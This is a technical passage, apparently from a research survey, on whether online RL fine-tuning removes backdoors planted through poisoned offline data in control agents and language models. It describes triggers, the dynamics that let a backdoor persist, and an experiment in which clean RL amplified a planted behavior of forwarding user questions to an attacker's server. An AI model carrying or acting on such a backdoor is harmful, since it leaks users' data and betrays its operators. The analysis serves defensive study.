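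The backdoor can activate much more often than its intended trigger occurs. Chen and colleagues found that the poisoned car at first also reacted when a single car passed. In tests with maneuvers that resembled the trigger, it failed to reach its destination in 78% to 100% of drives. Adding counterexamples to the dataset cut the failure rate to between 0% and 13%. They could not restrict the backdoor to one speed, and a trigger designed around cars passing at 60 mph worked from 25 to 80 mph.

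How often the agent encounters the trigger depends on both the trigger and the training environment. Training in busy traffic would often correct a loosely learned backdoor of this kind, but training on a quiet road might never do so. The driving agents that failed whenever something resembled the trigger still completed every ordinary test drive on the easiest maps, so those drives evidently contained few passing cars.

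A defender can also search for the trigger. *Plan2Cleanse (2026)* describes a search that uses as few trial games as possible to find sequences of opponent actions that give the agent a low return. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such search, so the agent meets a rare sequence only by chance.

### Events that occur naturally

Some triggers are ordinary parts of the task. In an example by Ashcraft and Karra, the agent crosses a grid to a green square while avoiding lava, and the trigger is a layout in which the lava squares form a cross or a "T". The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 clean tests and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 triggered ones. Because the "T" is a valid layout in the normal game, an agent trained on levels with randomly placed lava will see it repeatedly, and will earn nothing each time it steps into the lava.

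Ashcraft and Karra's other example involves a team that must surround a fleeing target. The trigger is a circle one step from complete, and the backdoored agent responds by holding back. Every successful chase passes through that situation, so the agent would encounter it often while training with the true reward. Ashcraft and Karra planted both behaviors by altering rewards during online training, and they did not test whether further training with the true reward would remove them.

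A trigger this common makes the backdoor easy for testers to notice, because a pursuer that never completes a capture fails the first ordinary test. A backdoor with a rare trigger is harder to find in testing, and online fine-tuning is also less likely to correct it because the agent seldom meets the trigger.

### What one visit teaches

When the agent does meet the trigger, it may still learn very slowly. Consider a triggered state with two actions, a good one with reward 1 and a planted bad one with reward 0. The policy picks the bad action with probability p, which it computes from a single adjustable number z, the log-odds of the bad action:

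z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The expected reward is 1 − p. Its derivative with respect to z is −p(1 − p), so a policy-gradient update with step size η changes z, on average, to

z − ηp(1 − p)

At p = 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) is only 0.0099. With η = 0.1, the first visit lowers z from 4.595 to 4.594, and even odds require z = 0. Adding up the visits needed along the way gives

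N ≈ (1/η) ∫ dz / (p(1 − p)) = (2z₀ + e^(z₀) − e^(−z₀)) / η

where the integral runs from 0 to the starting value z₀. Here e^(z₀) is 99, so N is about (9.2 + 99) / 0.1, or 1,080 visits. A policy that stores a separate preference for each action moves both at every update and needs about half as many, 540.

Most of those visits go into the first small change. The agent needs about 950 of them to bring p from 99% down to 90%, and only about 130 more to reach 50%. The starting probability therefore matters enormously:

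| Initial probability of the bad action | Visits to even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 133 |
| 99% | 1,082 |
| 99.9% | 10,128 |

The reason is that such a confident policy takes the good action on only 1% of visits. The bad action earns almost exactly the expected reward, so the agent learns little from it. The good action earns much more than expected, so the agent learns more each time it takes it. If the algorithm measures each reward against the policy's average, the rare good actions supply 99% of the expected change.

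At the rate estimated for the walking robot, 1,080 visits would take about 17 million steps. Sixteen visits would lower p from 99% to 98.98% on average, with an 85% chance that the agent would never try the good action during them.

With more than two actions, learning can be slower still. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyze policies that store a preference for each action. Each preference changes at the rate

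π(a) × U(a)

where π(a) is the probability of the action and U(a) is its advantage, meaning its expected reward minus the policy's average. A rare action gains slowly however good it is. Very bad actions make this worse, because they pull down the average and so give a mediocre favorite a positive advantage. In an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that began with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94% moved toward a suboptimal action and needed more than 7,000 updates to escape. In a similar simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods (2020)*, the policy spent about 8 million updates near a suboptimal action.

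This trap is better at preserving mediocre planted actions than terrible ones. BAFFLE's attacker looks for the most harmful action available, so few other actions are bad enough to make it look good.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, speeds up the escape. The 2020 simulation converged much faster with this bonus. In the two-action example, a bonus with weight 0.2 changes the update to ηp(1 − p)(1 + 0.2z) and cuts the number of visits from 1,080 to about 650.

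### Why a critic can be faster or slower

An off-policy critic, which learns from both stored and new transitions, removes part of this bottleneck because it learns from the bad action itself. Suppose that after training on the poisoned data, it estimates the bad action's value as 1.5, when the true value is 0, and correctly estimates the good action's value as 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, every visit multiplies the false value by 0.9. After four visits it has fallen to 0.98, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action switches to the good one.

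Reusing old transitions also helps. If the replay buffer starts empty and the algorithm makes one update per step with a batch of 256 transitions, it draws a transition recorded halfway through a 250,000-step run about 177 times by the end, so sixteen visits could be enough to correct the critic.

Other features of critic-based training hinder the correction. BAFFLE's poisoned records pair the trigger only with harmful actions, so the critic gets little data on good actions in triggered states. A pessimistic method such as CQL may therefore undervalue those actions. If the critic in the example values the good action at −0.5, the bad action's value can fall to its true level of 0 and still be higher. The agent then keeps taking the bad action unless it tries the good one through random exploration.

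The walking robot chooses torques from a continuous range, and training adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Many policy networks keep torques within their limits with the tanh function, whose slope is 1 − a² when its output is a. If the planted torque is at 99% of the limit, that slope is about 0.02, so the update shrinks to about 2% of its full size. This resembles the stall caused by p(1 − p), although the robot isn't choosing between two options.

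The penalty may also be small. A chance visit may last only a step or two, too short to reduce a walking robot's reward much. In the two-action example, a reward gap of 0.1 instead of 1 raises the number of visits from 1,080 to 10,800. A critic's other errors can mask a gap that small.

Finally, the agent may learn to avoid the trigger. If two cars passing at once has led to crashes, the critic lowers the value of the situations that come before, and the car may learn to change speed so that two cars rarely draw level with it. Its clean return improves and it encounters the trigger less often, but its response to the trigger may hardly change.

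### When the planted behavior earns more

All of this assumes that the planted behavior earns less reward than the alternative. If it earns more, the same update strengthens it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted the behavior with altered examples during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate sample answers. Poisoned pretraining text can also plant backdoors.

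The planted behavior was to forward the user's question to a server controlled by the attacker. After supervised fine-tuning, the models did this on 0% to 0.2% of prompts. Lai and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning on clean questions, rewarding correct answers. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned more reward than trying to solve it. The attacker did not tamper with the training data, the reward or the training program, but the server had to stay reachable throughout.

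The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen3-8B forwarded no training questions for the first 144 updates, but was forwarding nearly 100% of them by update 300. Claude Haiku 4.5's forwarding rate began to rise around update 40 and reached about 98%. A repeat with three random seeds showed the same pattern at lower levels, between 40% and 65%. The two-action formula would predict such a curve, since p(1 − p) is tiny when p is near 0 and largest when p is 0.5.

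In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to forward a question only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. This phrase occurred regularly in the clean training questions.

| Share of questions forwarded after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger needed: training questions | nearly 100% | about 98% (40–65% in the repeat) |
| No trigger needed: new kinds of questions | about 20% | about 13% |
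| Trigger version: phrase present | about 30% | about 73% |
| Trigger version: phrase absent | 0% | about 7% |

For Qwen3-8B, the figures for the trigger version come from new kinds of questions. When these questions contained the phrase, the model forwarded about 1% of them before reinforcement learning and about 30% after 220 updates. Training on clean data therefore made the backdoor stronger and kept it selective.

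There is good evidence that reward caused the rise in forwarding. In Qwen3-8B, forwarded answers began to score higher than the others around update 80, well before forwarding became common. In a separate run, the model's accuracy rose from 44% to 97% while its forwarding rate rose from 2% to 97%, so most of the improvement came from the server's answers. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B never contacted the server.

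Lai and colleagues prepared another model with less poisoning, 2% of the examples, and ran the same 600 updates, but the behavior did not grow. Training can reward the behavior only if the agent meets the trigger and sometimes produces the behavior. With the batch sizes listed for Qwen3-8B, the model writes 64 answers per update. A behavior with a probability of 0.2% would appear about once every eight updates, while one with a probability of 0.001% would probably not appear in 600.

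Training can also reinforce behavior that earns no reward. In another test, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B copied it. The reward depended only on the answer, but the algorithm reinforced the whole response. On new questions about 3D printers, the model's mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so this version of the attack failed on that model.

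Lai and colleagues expect that clean training would suppress a planted behavior that lowers the reward, but they did not test one. Their setting also differs from robot control. The training questions came from a fixed collection, so the model did not have to find the trigger by exploring. The outside server also supplied the backdoor's advantage. A robot's backdoor could have a similar advantage if the planted behavior were a shortcut that the reward function does not penalize.

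The two-action model combines both influences. If the agent visits the triggered state on a share v of its steps, and the good action earns Δ more than the planted one, the expected change in the log-odds of the planted action per environment step is

−η × v × Δ × p(1 − p)

The visit rate v determines how quickly online training changes the backdoor, and the sign of Δ determines whether the backdoor weakens or strengthens. If the trigger is a patch that never appears in the environment, v is zero and the planted behavior's true reward has no effect. BAFFLE's walking trigger probably has a small v and a positive Δ, so direct practice should weaken the backdoor, but perhaps too slowly to matter within a normal run. In the language model experiments, v was large and Δ was negative, and clean training made a behavior that had almost never appeared the usual one.

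## How learning in visited states changes behavior in unvisited ones

Premise 3, that training on other states leaves the response to the trigger unchanged, can fail in a neural network because the network uses the same weights for every state. Interference is a change in behavior in one state caused by training in another. For small updates, a short calculation gives its size.

### The effect of one update on another state

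Let f(x) be one output of the policy in state x, such as the torque at one joint. Its gradient ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change if each weight rose slightly. A plain gradient update on state x changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η e ∇f(x)

where η is the learning rate and e is an error signal, positive when training favors a higher output. If the policy imitates recorded actions, e is the recorded action minus f(x). If it follows a critic, e is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action.

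The same weights produce the output in every other state x′, which therefore changes by approximately

∇f(x′) · Δθ = η e K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) derives this result for both policies and critics. If the inner product K is positive, the two outputs move in the same direction. If it is negative, they move in opposite directions, and if it is zero, the output at x′ does not change.

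A backdoor consists of a gap between the output in a triggered state x_T and the output in the same state without the trigger, x_C:

G = f(x_T) − f(x_C)

An update on state x changes this gap by approximately

η e [K(x_T, x) − K(x_C, x)]

The gap can therefore stay almost the same while both outputs move a long way. Take a linear policy with two features, which are (1, 0.2) in the clean state and (1, 1) in the triggered state. The gradient of a linear policy is its feature vector, so K is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 between the clean state and itself, and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 between the triggered and clean states. If ηe = 1, one update on the clean state moves the clean output by 1.04, the triggered output by 1.2 and the gap by only 0.16. With starting weights of (2, −5), the numbers are:

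| | Clean output | Triggered output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| After an update that raises the clean output | 2.04 | −1.8 | −3.84 |
| After an update that lowers the clean output | −0.04 | −4.2 | −4.16 |

Whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on which way the clean action needed to move, which is unrelated to the trigger. Closing the gap would take 25 upward updates and raise the clean output by 26 units. Training normally stops changing the clean output long before that, once the clean action is right. The gap does not change if K(x_T, x) equals K(x_C, x) for every clean state x, as it does when the trigger is an input that clean states never use.

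Training on several clean states can close the gap. Suppose the agent also visits a state with features (1, −0.2), and that the correct output is 2 in both clean states. With weights of (2, −5), the outputs are 1 and 3. Correcting both errors brings the second weight to zero, which eliminates the gap. Clean training can repair the trigger weight here because that weight also causes mistakes in clean states. A well-made backdoor causes few such mistakes. The poisoned walking agents in *BAFFLE*, for example, lost only 3% of their clean performance.

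Unlike a linear policy, a network can also protect a backdoor from clean training with hidden units that output zero in every clean state. Many networks are built from units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If z is negative in every clean state and positive only when the trigger appears, the weights into and out of that unit receive zero gradient during clean training. Such a unit could detect an unusual combination of three velocity readings, even if each reading is ordinary. The protection is incomplete in a deep network because clean training changes the earlier layers that supply the unit's inputs. The unit may then stop responding to the trigger or start responding to other states as well.

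This is a first-order approximation. Adam rescales the update for each weight, and K changes as the network learns. Still, a researcher who knows the trigger could compute these inner products before fine-tuning and then check whether the gap changes as predicted.

### Interference in real networks

Interference in deep networks can be large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Atari games and counted the states in which the highest-valued action changed after a single update. For DoubleDQN, a standard Q-learning agent, it changed in about 9% of states, although each update used only 32 transitions. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, it still changed in about 5%. The rate fell sharply when they trained only a linear function of fixed features, which suggests that deep learning is a main cause.

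*BAFFLE*'s walking agents have networks more like those in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which reports K for critics on three simulated robots, including Walker2d. In deeper networks, K's cross terms between different state-action pairs tended to be larger relative to each pair's own term. Width had no clear effect. But these networks had random initial weights, so training may change the pattern.

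Despite the Atari result, a backdoor might survive more than a few updates. Schaul and colleagues sampled their states from the replay buffer, so the agent had visited all of them. When two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the next update may reverse it again. Fewer actions changed under an algorithm that widens the differences in value between actions. A planted action should likewise be harder to dislodge if the critic assigns it a much higher value than the alternatives.

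Changes in random directions also add up slowly. If each update moves the gap by 0.001 in a random direction, 500,000 updates move it by about 0.001 × √500,000, or 0.7. If every update moved it in the same direction, the total would be 500. To predict whether a backdoor will survive, a researcher needs to know both how much clean training moves the outputs and whether it pushes them consistently in one direction.

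### Skills lost before the agent could use them

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that behavior in unvisited states can decay. It divides a task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only by getting through the CLOSE ones. A pre-trained agent may already be competent in FAR states, but while it practices only in CLOSE states, interference from that training can destroy its skill in FAR ones.

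One of their toy examples has only two parameters. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. It observes the number −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of stepping right increases with wo + b, where o is the observation. The gradient of wo + b with respect to w and b is (o, 1), so the inner product between the two legs of the trip is

K = (−c)(c) + 1 × 1 = 1 − c²

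The agent starts with a policy trained only for the return trip, so it has to learn to go right on the way out. With c = 1, K is zero, and learning this doesn't affect the return trip. With c = 0.1, an update that raises the output by 1.01 on the way out also raises it by 0.99 on the way back, so the agent forgets how to return. In the experiments, the agent forgot more when c was smaller and when the apple was farther away. In this calculation, the return skill disappears even though the gap between the two outputs barely changes. The specific planted action disappeared in the same way in the earlier linear example.

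Wołczyk and colleagues then tested large networks on NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The pre-trained policy had learned offline, by imitating a rule-based bot on 115 billion recorded transitions. It rarely got beyond the first level, so later levels were FAR states. Online fine-tuning with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO made it much worse:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
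| Pre-trained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained online from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioral cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

The last three methods are ways to retain old behavior. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for that behavior. Behavioral cloning keeps training the policy on stored examples of it. Kickstarting penalizes departures from the old policy in the states that the agent now visits. The best of these methods more than doubled the pre-trained score, so plain fine-tuning had failed largely because the network lost abilities from pre-training. To test FAR states directly, the researchers started the agents from 200 saved games at level 4. Plain fine-tuning lowered performance there, while kickstarting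 and behavioral cloning raised it.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent was pre-trained on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned by playing from Room 1. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped while it was still learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7, but did not return to its original level. In runs that used behavioral cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the rate stayed stable throughout.

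The third experiment is closer to the walking robot. A simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. Its policy, which had four layers of 256 units, could already do the last two tasks every time. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate at the final task was zero, although it had not yet reached that task in training. The policy still assigned high probability to some of the correct actions, but by 500,000 steps those probabilities had collapsed too. When the agent relearned the task, it found a different solution.

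The network had a separate output layer for each of the four tasks. While the arm practiced the first two, the output layers for the last two received no training signal, so the skill must have been lost mainly through changes in the shared layers underneath. Changes in shared layers could also disrupt a backdoor, even if fine-tuning left the weights specific to it untouched.

More training before the first visit made the loss worse. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much the pre-trained skill sped up learning, on a scale where 0 means no benefit over starting from scratch and 1 is the maximum. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.28 for pulling out the peg when the sequence began with one unfamiliar task, and 0.03 when it began with four. Behavioral cloning stayed above 0.9 in both cases. When the familiar tasks came first, the agent kept practicing them and did not forget them. The researchers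 also varied the network from two to four layers and from 256 to 1,024 units per layer, and found no clear link between size and forgetting.

In later work on offline-to-online training, Li and colleagues traced failed fine-tuning runs to diverging value estimates and sharply rising critic errors on the offline dataset. Online training can therefore make a critic's estimates much less accurate for recorded states that the agent no longer visits, which could include states containing the trigger.

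### Comparing a lost skill with a lost backdoor

These experiments show that premise 3 is false for ordinary deep networks. However, every behavior that faded was a useful skill, and a planted response differs from a skill in several ways, so the experiments do not establish that fine-tuning removes backdoors.

A skill such as pushing an object around a wall is easy to break because it takes a long series of accurate movements. The arm's success rate reached zero while many of its individual actions were still right. A backdoor that makes a robot fall may survive errors that would ruin a skill, because a robot can fall in many ways. Fine-tuning could therefore change the backdoor's torques considerably without making them safe.

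A triggered state may also be much closer to familiar ones than a new dungeon level is. *BAFFLE*'s trigger changes only three of the walking robot's 17 readings. How this closeness affects behavior depends on what the network loses. If it stops detecting the trigger, the other 14 readings should produce something like normal walking. If it still detects the trigger but its planted response has drifted, the result may be another bad movement, because nothing in clean training favors a good response to the trigger.

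Wołczyk and colleagues tested the effect of distance by having the arm perform two tasks with a constant c added to every observation, then the same tasks without it. The agent, pre-trained on the unshifted versions, forgot nothing with c = 0.01, part of its skill with c = 0.1 and all of it with c = 1 or 10. With the smallest shift, the old policy presumably still worked, so the agent had little to learn. The correct movements were the same in both versions, whereas a backdoor pairs two similar states with opposite actions. Training that makes the outputs for the two states more alike would therefore preserve the skill in this experiment but weaken a backdoor.

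Interference also depends on how much the agent has to learn. The arm had to learn two entirely new tasks, whereas a backdoored walker that already walks only needs to improve at one, which should mean smaller error signals and less interference. Interference can still occur in this case, as it did in NetHack, where the agent was also fine-tuned on the game it had learned offline.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less than imitation

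Research on large pre-trained models suggests the opposite. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested their older abilities. Three comparisons used a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The fourth used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, which was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. In all four comparisons, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities at similar performance on the new task.

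The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single input x is

Σ_a π₀(a | x) log [π₀(a | x) / π(a | x)]

where π₀ is the original policy and π the new one. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%.

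Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to the source of the training data. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on outputs it has just produced, so each update shifts probability among things it already does. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it toward examples it would almost never produce. To test this explanation, they compared four training methods. Models trained only on their own correct answers forgot about as little as those trained with full reinforcement learning, while models trained on both good and bad answers written by others forgot about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The source of the data was therefore the decisive factor. When supervised fine-tuning used labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

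If an online stage preserves old abilities, it may preserve a backdoor too. But the result has limited bearing on the walking robot. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC, which are common in offline-to-online control. These algorithms reuse old transitions, so the explanation based on fresh, self-generated data does not fully apply to them. The KL divergence is also an average over inputs from the new task, so a small value on clean inputs is weak evidence of how the policy responds to one particular trigger.

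On-policy training can also cause forgetting by itself. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. Both versions used the same answers, so only the order could explain a difference. In one coding experiment, the model's success rate on each question fell from its peak during training by an average of 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. As the model improves, the mix of problems and answers it learns from changes, and it can lose earlier abilities. Mixing in past successes reduced the loss, but those successes would not include triggered inputs if none appeared in training.

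### Sparse updates

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. If the same were true of control policies, a backdoor might survive because most of the weights that encode it would not change.

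However, much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format. A weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so an update of 3 × 10⁻⁶ leaves it unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparse updates to this rounding combined with the small learning rates typical of reinforcement learning on language models. The gradients are dense. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

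The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning remains within bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) applies a stricter test designed for that format and reports 2.8% of weights unchanged in one supervised case, compared with 36.3% and 53.8% in two reinforcement learning cases. All these measurements come from language models. Small robot controllers usually train in 32-bit precision with learning rates around 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate in the rounding example, so there is little reason to expect their updates to be sparse.

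### Forgetting in robot policies

The most detailed evidence on control comes from *Simple Recipe Works*. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, large pre-trained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models learned simulated manipulation tasks in sequence through on-policy reinforcement learning, without returning to earlier tasks. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The models showed almost no forgetting, even over 30 tasks.

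To find out why, Hu and colleagues removed one part of the recipe at a time. The last column below gives the success rate on tasks left out of fine-tuning, the closest parallel to behavior in unvisited states. Before fine-tuning, the large model's rate was about 51%.

| Training | Average success on trained tasks | Success lost on earlier tasks, in percentage points | Success on tasks outside the fine-tuning |
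|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Network of 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |

Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. Hu and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the gradient for a new task overlapped with the weights that mattered for older ones. The overlap averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one, which fits the idea that large networks have more capacity to learn without interference.

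The arm policy in the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues has about 0.2 million parameters and was trained without LoRA, using an off-policy algorithm. Typical agents for simulated walking are far more like this policy than like a vision-language-action model, so interference should threaten a backdoor more in a small walking controller than in a large robot model fine-tuned with LoRA. But *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing evaluations systematically overestimate the large models' resistance to forgetting, and moves the tests from simulation to physical robots.

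### Resets and longer training

A developer can cause far more forgetting by replacing weights with new random ones. Some developers do this to improve learning, because networks can become less adaptable as they train. Huang and colleagues showed this loss of adaptability on a maze task. They trained policies offline for between 250,000 and 2 million updates, after which all had similar scores, and then fine-tuned them online. Policies trained longer offline improved less online, and those trained for 1 million or 2 million updates improved very little. If long offline training makes a policy harder to change in general, it may also make a planted response harder to remove, though the experiment did not test that.

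The effect of a reset depends on what the developer replaces and what data remain:

- **The last layer.** Wołczyk and colleagues reset the last layers of the arm's policy and critic. Fine-tuning still benefited from pre-training, so the earlier layers had kept useful features. They could also keep a feature that detects a trigger. The planted action would be gone, but the new random weights attached to that feature could produce some other response to the trigger.
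- **The policy only.** REFIT, the method by Huang and colleagues that trains a new policy to copy the old one, leaves the critic in place. A poisoned critic may still overvalue the planted action. It can teach that action to the new policy directly only if triggered states appear in the training batches.
- **All networks.** Li and colleagues treat RLPD, an algorithm that starts online training with random networks and the offline dataset, as a full reset after pre-training. This erases every learned response, but the agent can learn the backdoor again if the dataset is poisoned.

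Some developers repeatedly reset networks during online training. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this to stop agents from relying too heavily on their earliest experience. Performance recovered quickly after each reset because the agent kept its replay buffer. On one task, recovery took only a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well severely hurt performance. The fast recovery shows that an agent can rebuild much of its behavior from stored data alone.

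Longer training without resets is a less certain way to remove a backdoor. It gives interference and any weight decay more time to act, but the speed of forgetting varies. The arm lost its skill within 100,000 steps, while the large robot models kept theirs through 30 tasks. The number of steps in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many another would need, unless the two use similar networks and training methods.

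## What happens when the poisoned data stay in the replay buffer

Many developers keep training on the offline dataset after online practice begins. If the dataset is poisoned, the agent goes on learning from triggered states that it never visits. Premise 1 then fails, but the backdoor may be even more likely to survive, because the poisoned records can maintain it or restore it after interference has weakened it.

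No published experiment appears to test this with a planted trigger. The studies of retention schemes discussed here used unpoisoned datasets, so their implications for backdoors are inferred from how each algorithm selects and uses its data. One other study poisoned only the rewards and planted no trigger.

### How often training returns to the poisoned records

The simplest scheme loads the whole dataset into the replay buffer, adds each new transition, and samples uniformly. The dataset's share of the buffer shrinks as the agent collects more experience, but slowly. If a poisoner has altered 10% of a million records, the poisoned share after 250,000 online steps is

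100,000 / 1,250,000 = 8%

Other developers keep the old and new data in separate buffers and take a fixed share of each batch from both. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, which takes half of every batch from each buffer. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training physical robots, builds on RLPD and samples the same way. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) also trains on a mixture of old and new data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), Zhou, Peng and colleagues ran Cal-QL with the old data retained, taking a quarter of each batch from the old data on simulated kitchen tasks and half on the other tasks.

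With half-and-half sampling, a batch of 256 contains 128 old records, of which 12.8 are poisoned on average. Over 250,000 updates, that makes 3.2 million presentations, counting one each time a poisoned record appears in a batch. The table compares the schemes for a million-record dataset with 10% poisoning and one update per environment step:

| Scheme | Poisoned share of a batch at the start | Share after 250,000 steps | Poisoned presentations |
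|---|---|---|---|
| One buffer, seeded with the dataset | 10% | 8% | 5.7 million |
| Half of each batch from the dataset | 5% | 5% | 3.2 million |
| A quarter of each batch from the dataset | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.6 million |
| No offline data | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The seeded buffer supplies the most poisoned samples here because the dataset is large compared with the new experience. With a small dataset, the order reverses. Zhou and colleagues collected only about 17,000 transitions for a physical robot arm. If a tenth of them were poisoned, they would make up 0.6% of a seeded buffer after 250,000 steps, while half-and-half sampling would still put an average of 12.8 in every batch.

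For comparison, an offline stage of a million updates with the same batch size presents poisoned records 25.6 million times. Half-and-half sampling adds an eighth as many presentations at one update per step, but some algorithms update far more often. Nakamoto and colleagues compare their method with RLPD at 20 updates per step, which would give 64 million presentations in 250,000 steps. RLPD starts with random networks and so inherits no backdoor, but it would train on the poisoned records two and a half times as often as the offline algorithm did.

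Natural encounters with the trigger provide very little clean data to counter the poisoned data. With the estimated 16 encounters for the walking robot, half-and-half sampling would draw the resulting transitions about 2,000 times in total, or once for every 1,600 draws of poisoned transitions.

A developer can sometimes reduce the old data's share of each batch with little loss of performance. Ball and colleagues found that RLPD was not very sensitive to this share. Taking 25% of each batch from the old data slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but it made learning slower and less consistent on tasks with sparse rewards.

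### Sampling records that match the current policy

Instead of fixing a ratio, a developer can favor records that resemble the agent's current behavior. Song, Lee and Park (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, start with the whole dataset in the buffer and recalculate the sampling weights every 1,000 steps. Ideally, the weight of a record would be

d(s) × π(a | s)

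where d(s) is how often the current policy visits the state and π(a | s) is how likely it is to take the recorded action there. Because d(s) is hard to estimate, they treat it as the same for every state and use only the action probability.

This simplification drops d(s), the only factor that would exclude triggered states. If the agent never visits a triggered state, d(s) is zero, so the ideal weight is also zero. Without d(s), a poisoned record looks typical of current behavior as long as the policy would still take the planted action.

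However, the method gives every record in a trajectory the same weight, based on the average log-probability of the trajectory's actions. BAFFLE alters records at random, so most long trajectories would contain a similar share of poisoned records. The weighting therefore cannot single them out, and it reduces their use only by favoring new data in general.

The size of this effect depends on a temperature setting λ. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of the clean recorded actions by 2 and leaves that of the planted actions unchanged. With 10% poisoning, the average log-probability falls by 1.8, and the weight of old trajectories relative to new ones becomes exp(−1.8/λ). Song and colleagues use λ = 5 with Cal-QL and λ = 0.5 with two other algorithms. After 250,000 steps, the poisoned share of a batch would be 7.4% with λ = 5 and about 1% with λ = 0.5.

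A developer might adopt the method anyway for its performance. On walking and running tasks with medium-quality datasets, it averaged a score of 86.7, compared with 82.3 for half-and-half sampling and 70.3 for uniform sampling from a seeded buffer. The share of new data rose fastest when the offline dataset was poor.

### What a critic learns from a poisoned record

In the earlier example of a poisoned walking record, the attacker replaced the action with a harmful one and raised the reward from 2.6 to 3.9. If the attacker leaves the next state unchanged, the record falsely shows that the harmful action earned a high reward and that the robot kept walking afterward. The second falsehood affects the critic much more than the first.

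Suppose ordinary walking earns 2.6 per step and γ is 0.99. The value of a normal walking state is then 2.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 260, and the critic's target for the planted action is

3.9 + 0.99 × 260 = 261.3

An ordinary action has a value of 260, so the planted action looks slightly better. If online practice then raises the walking reward to 3.5 per step, normal states become worth 350, and the target for the planted action rises to 350.4. Each time the critic trains on the old record, it combines the false reward with its latest estimate of the next state's value, so better walking also raises the value of the planted action.

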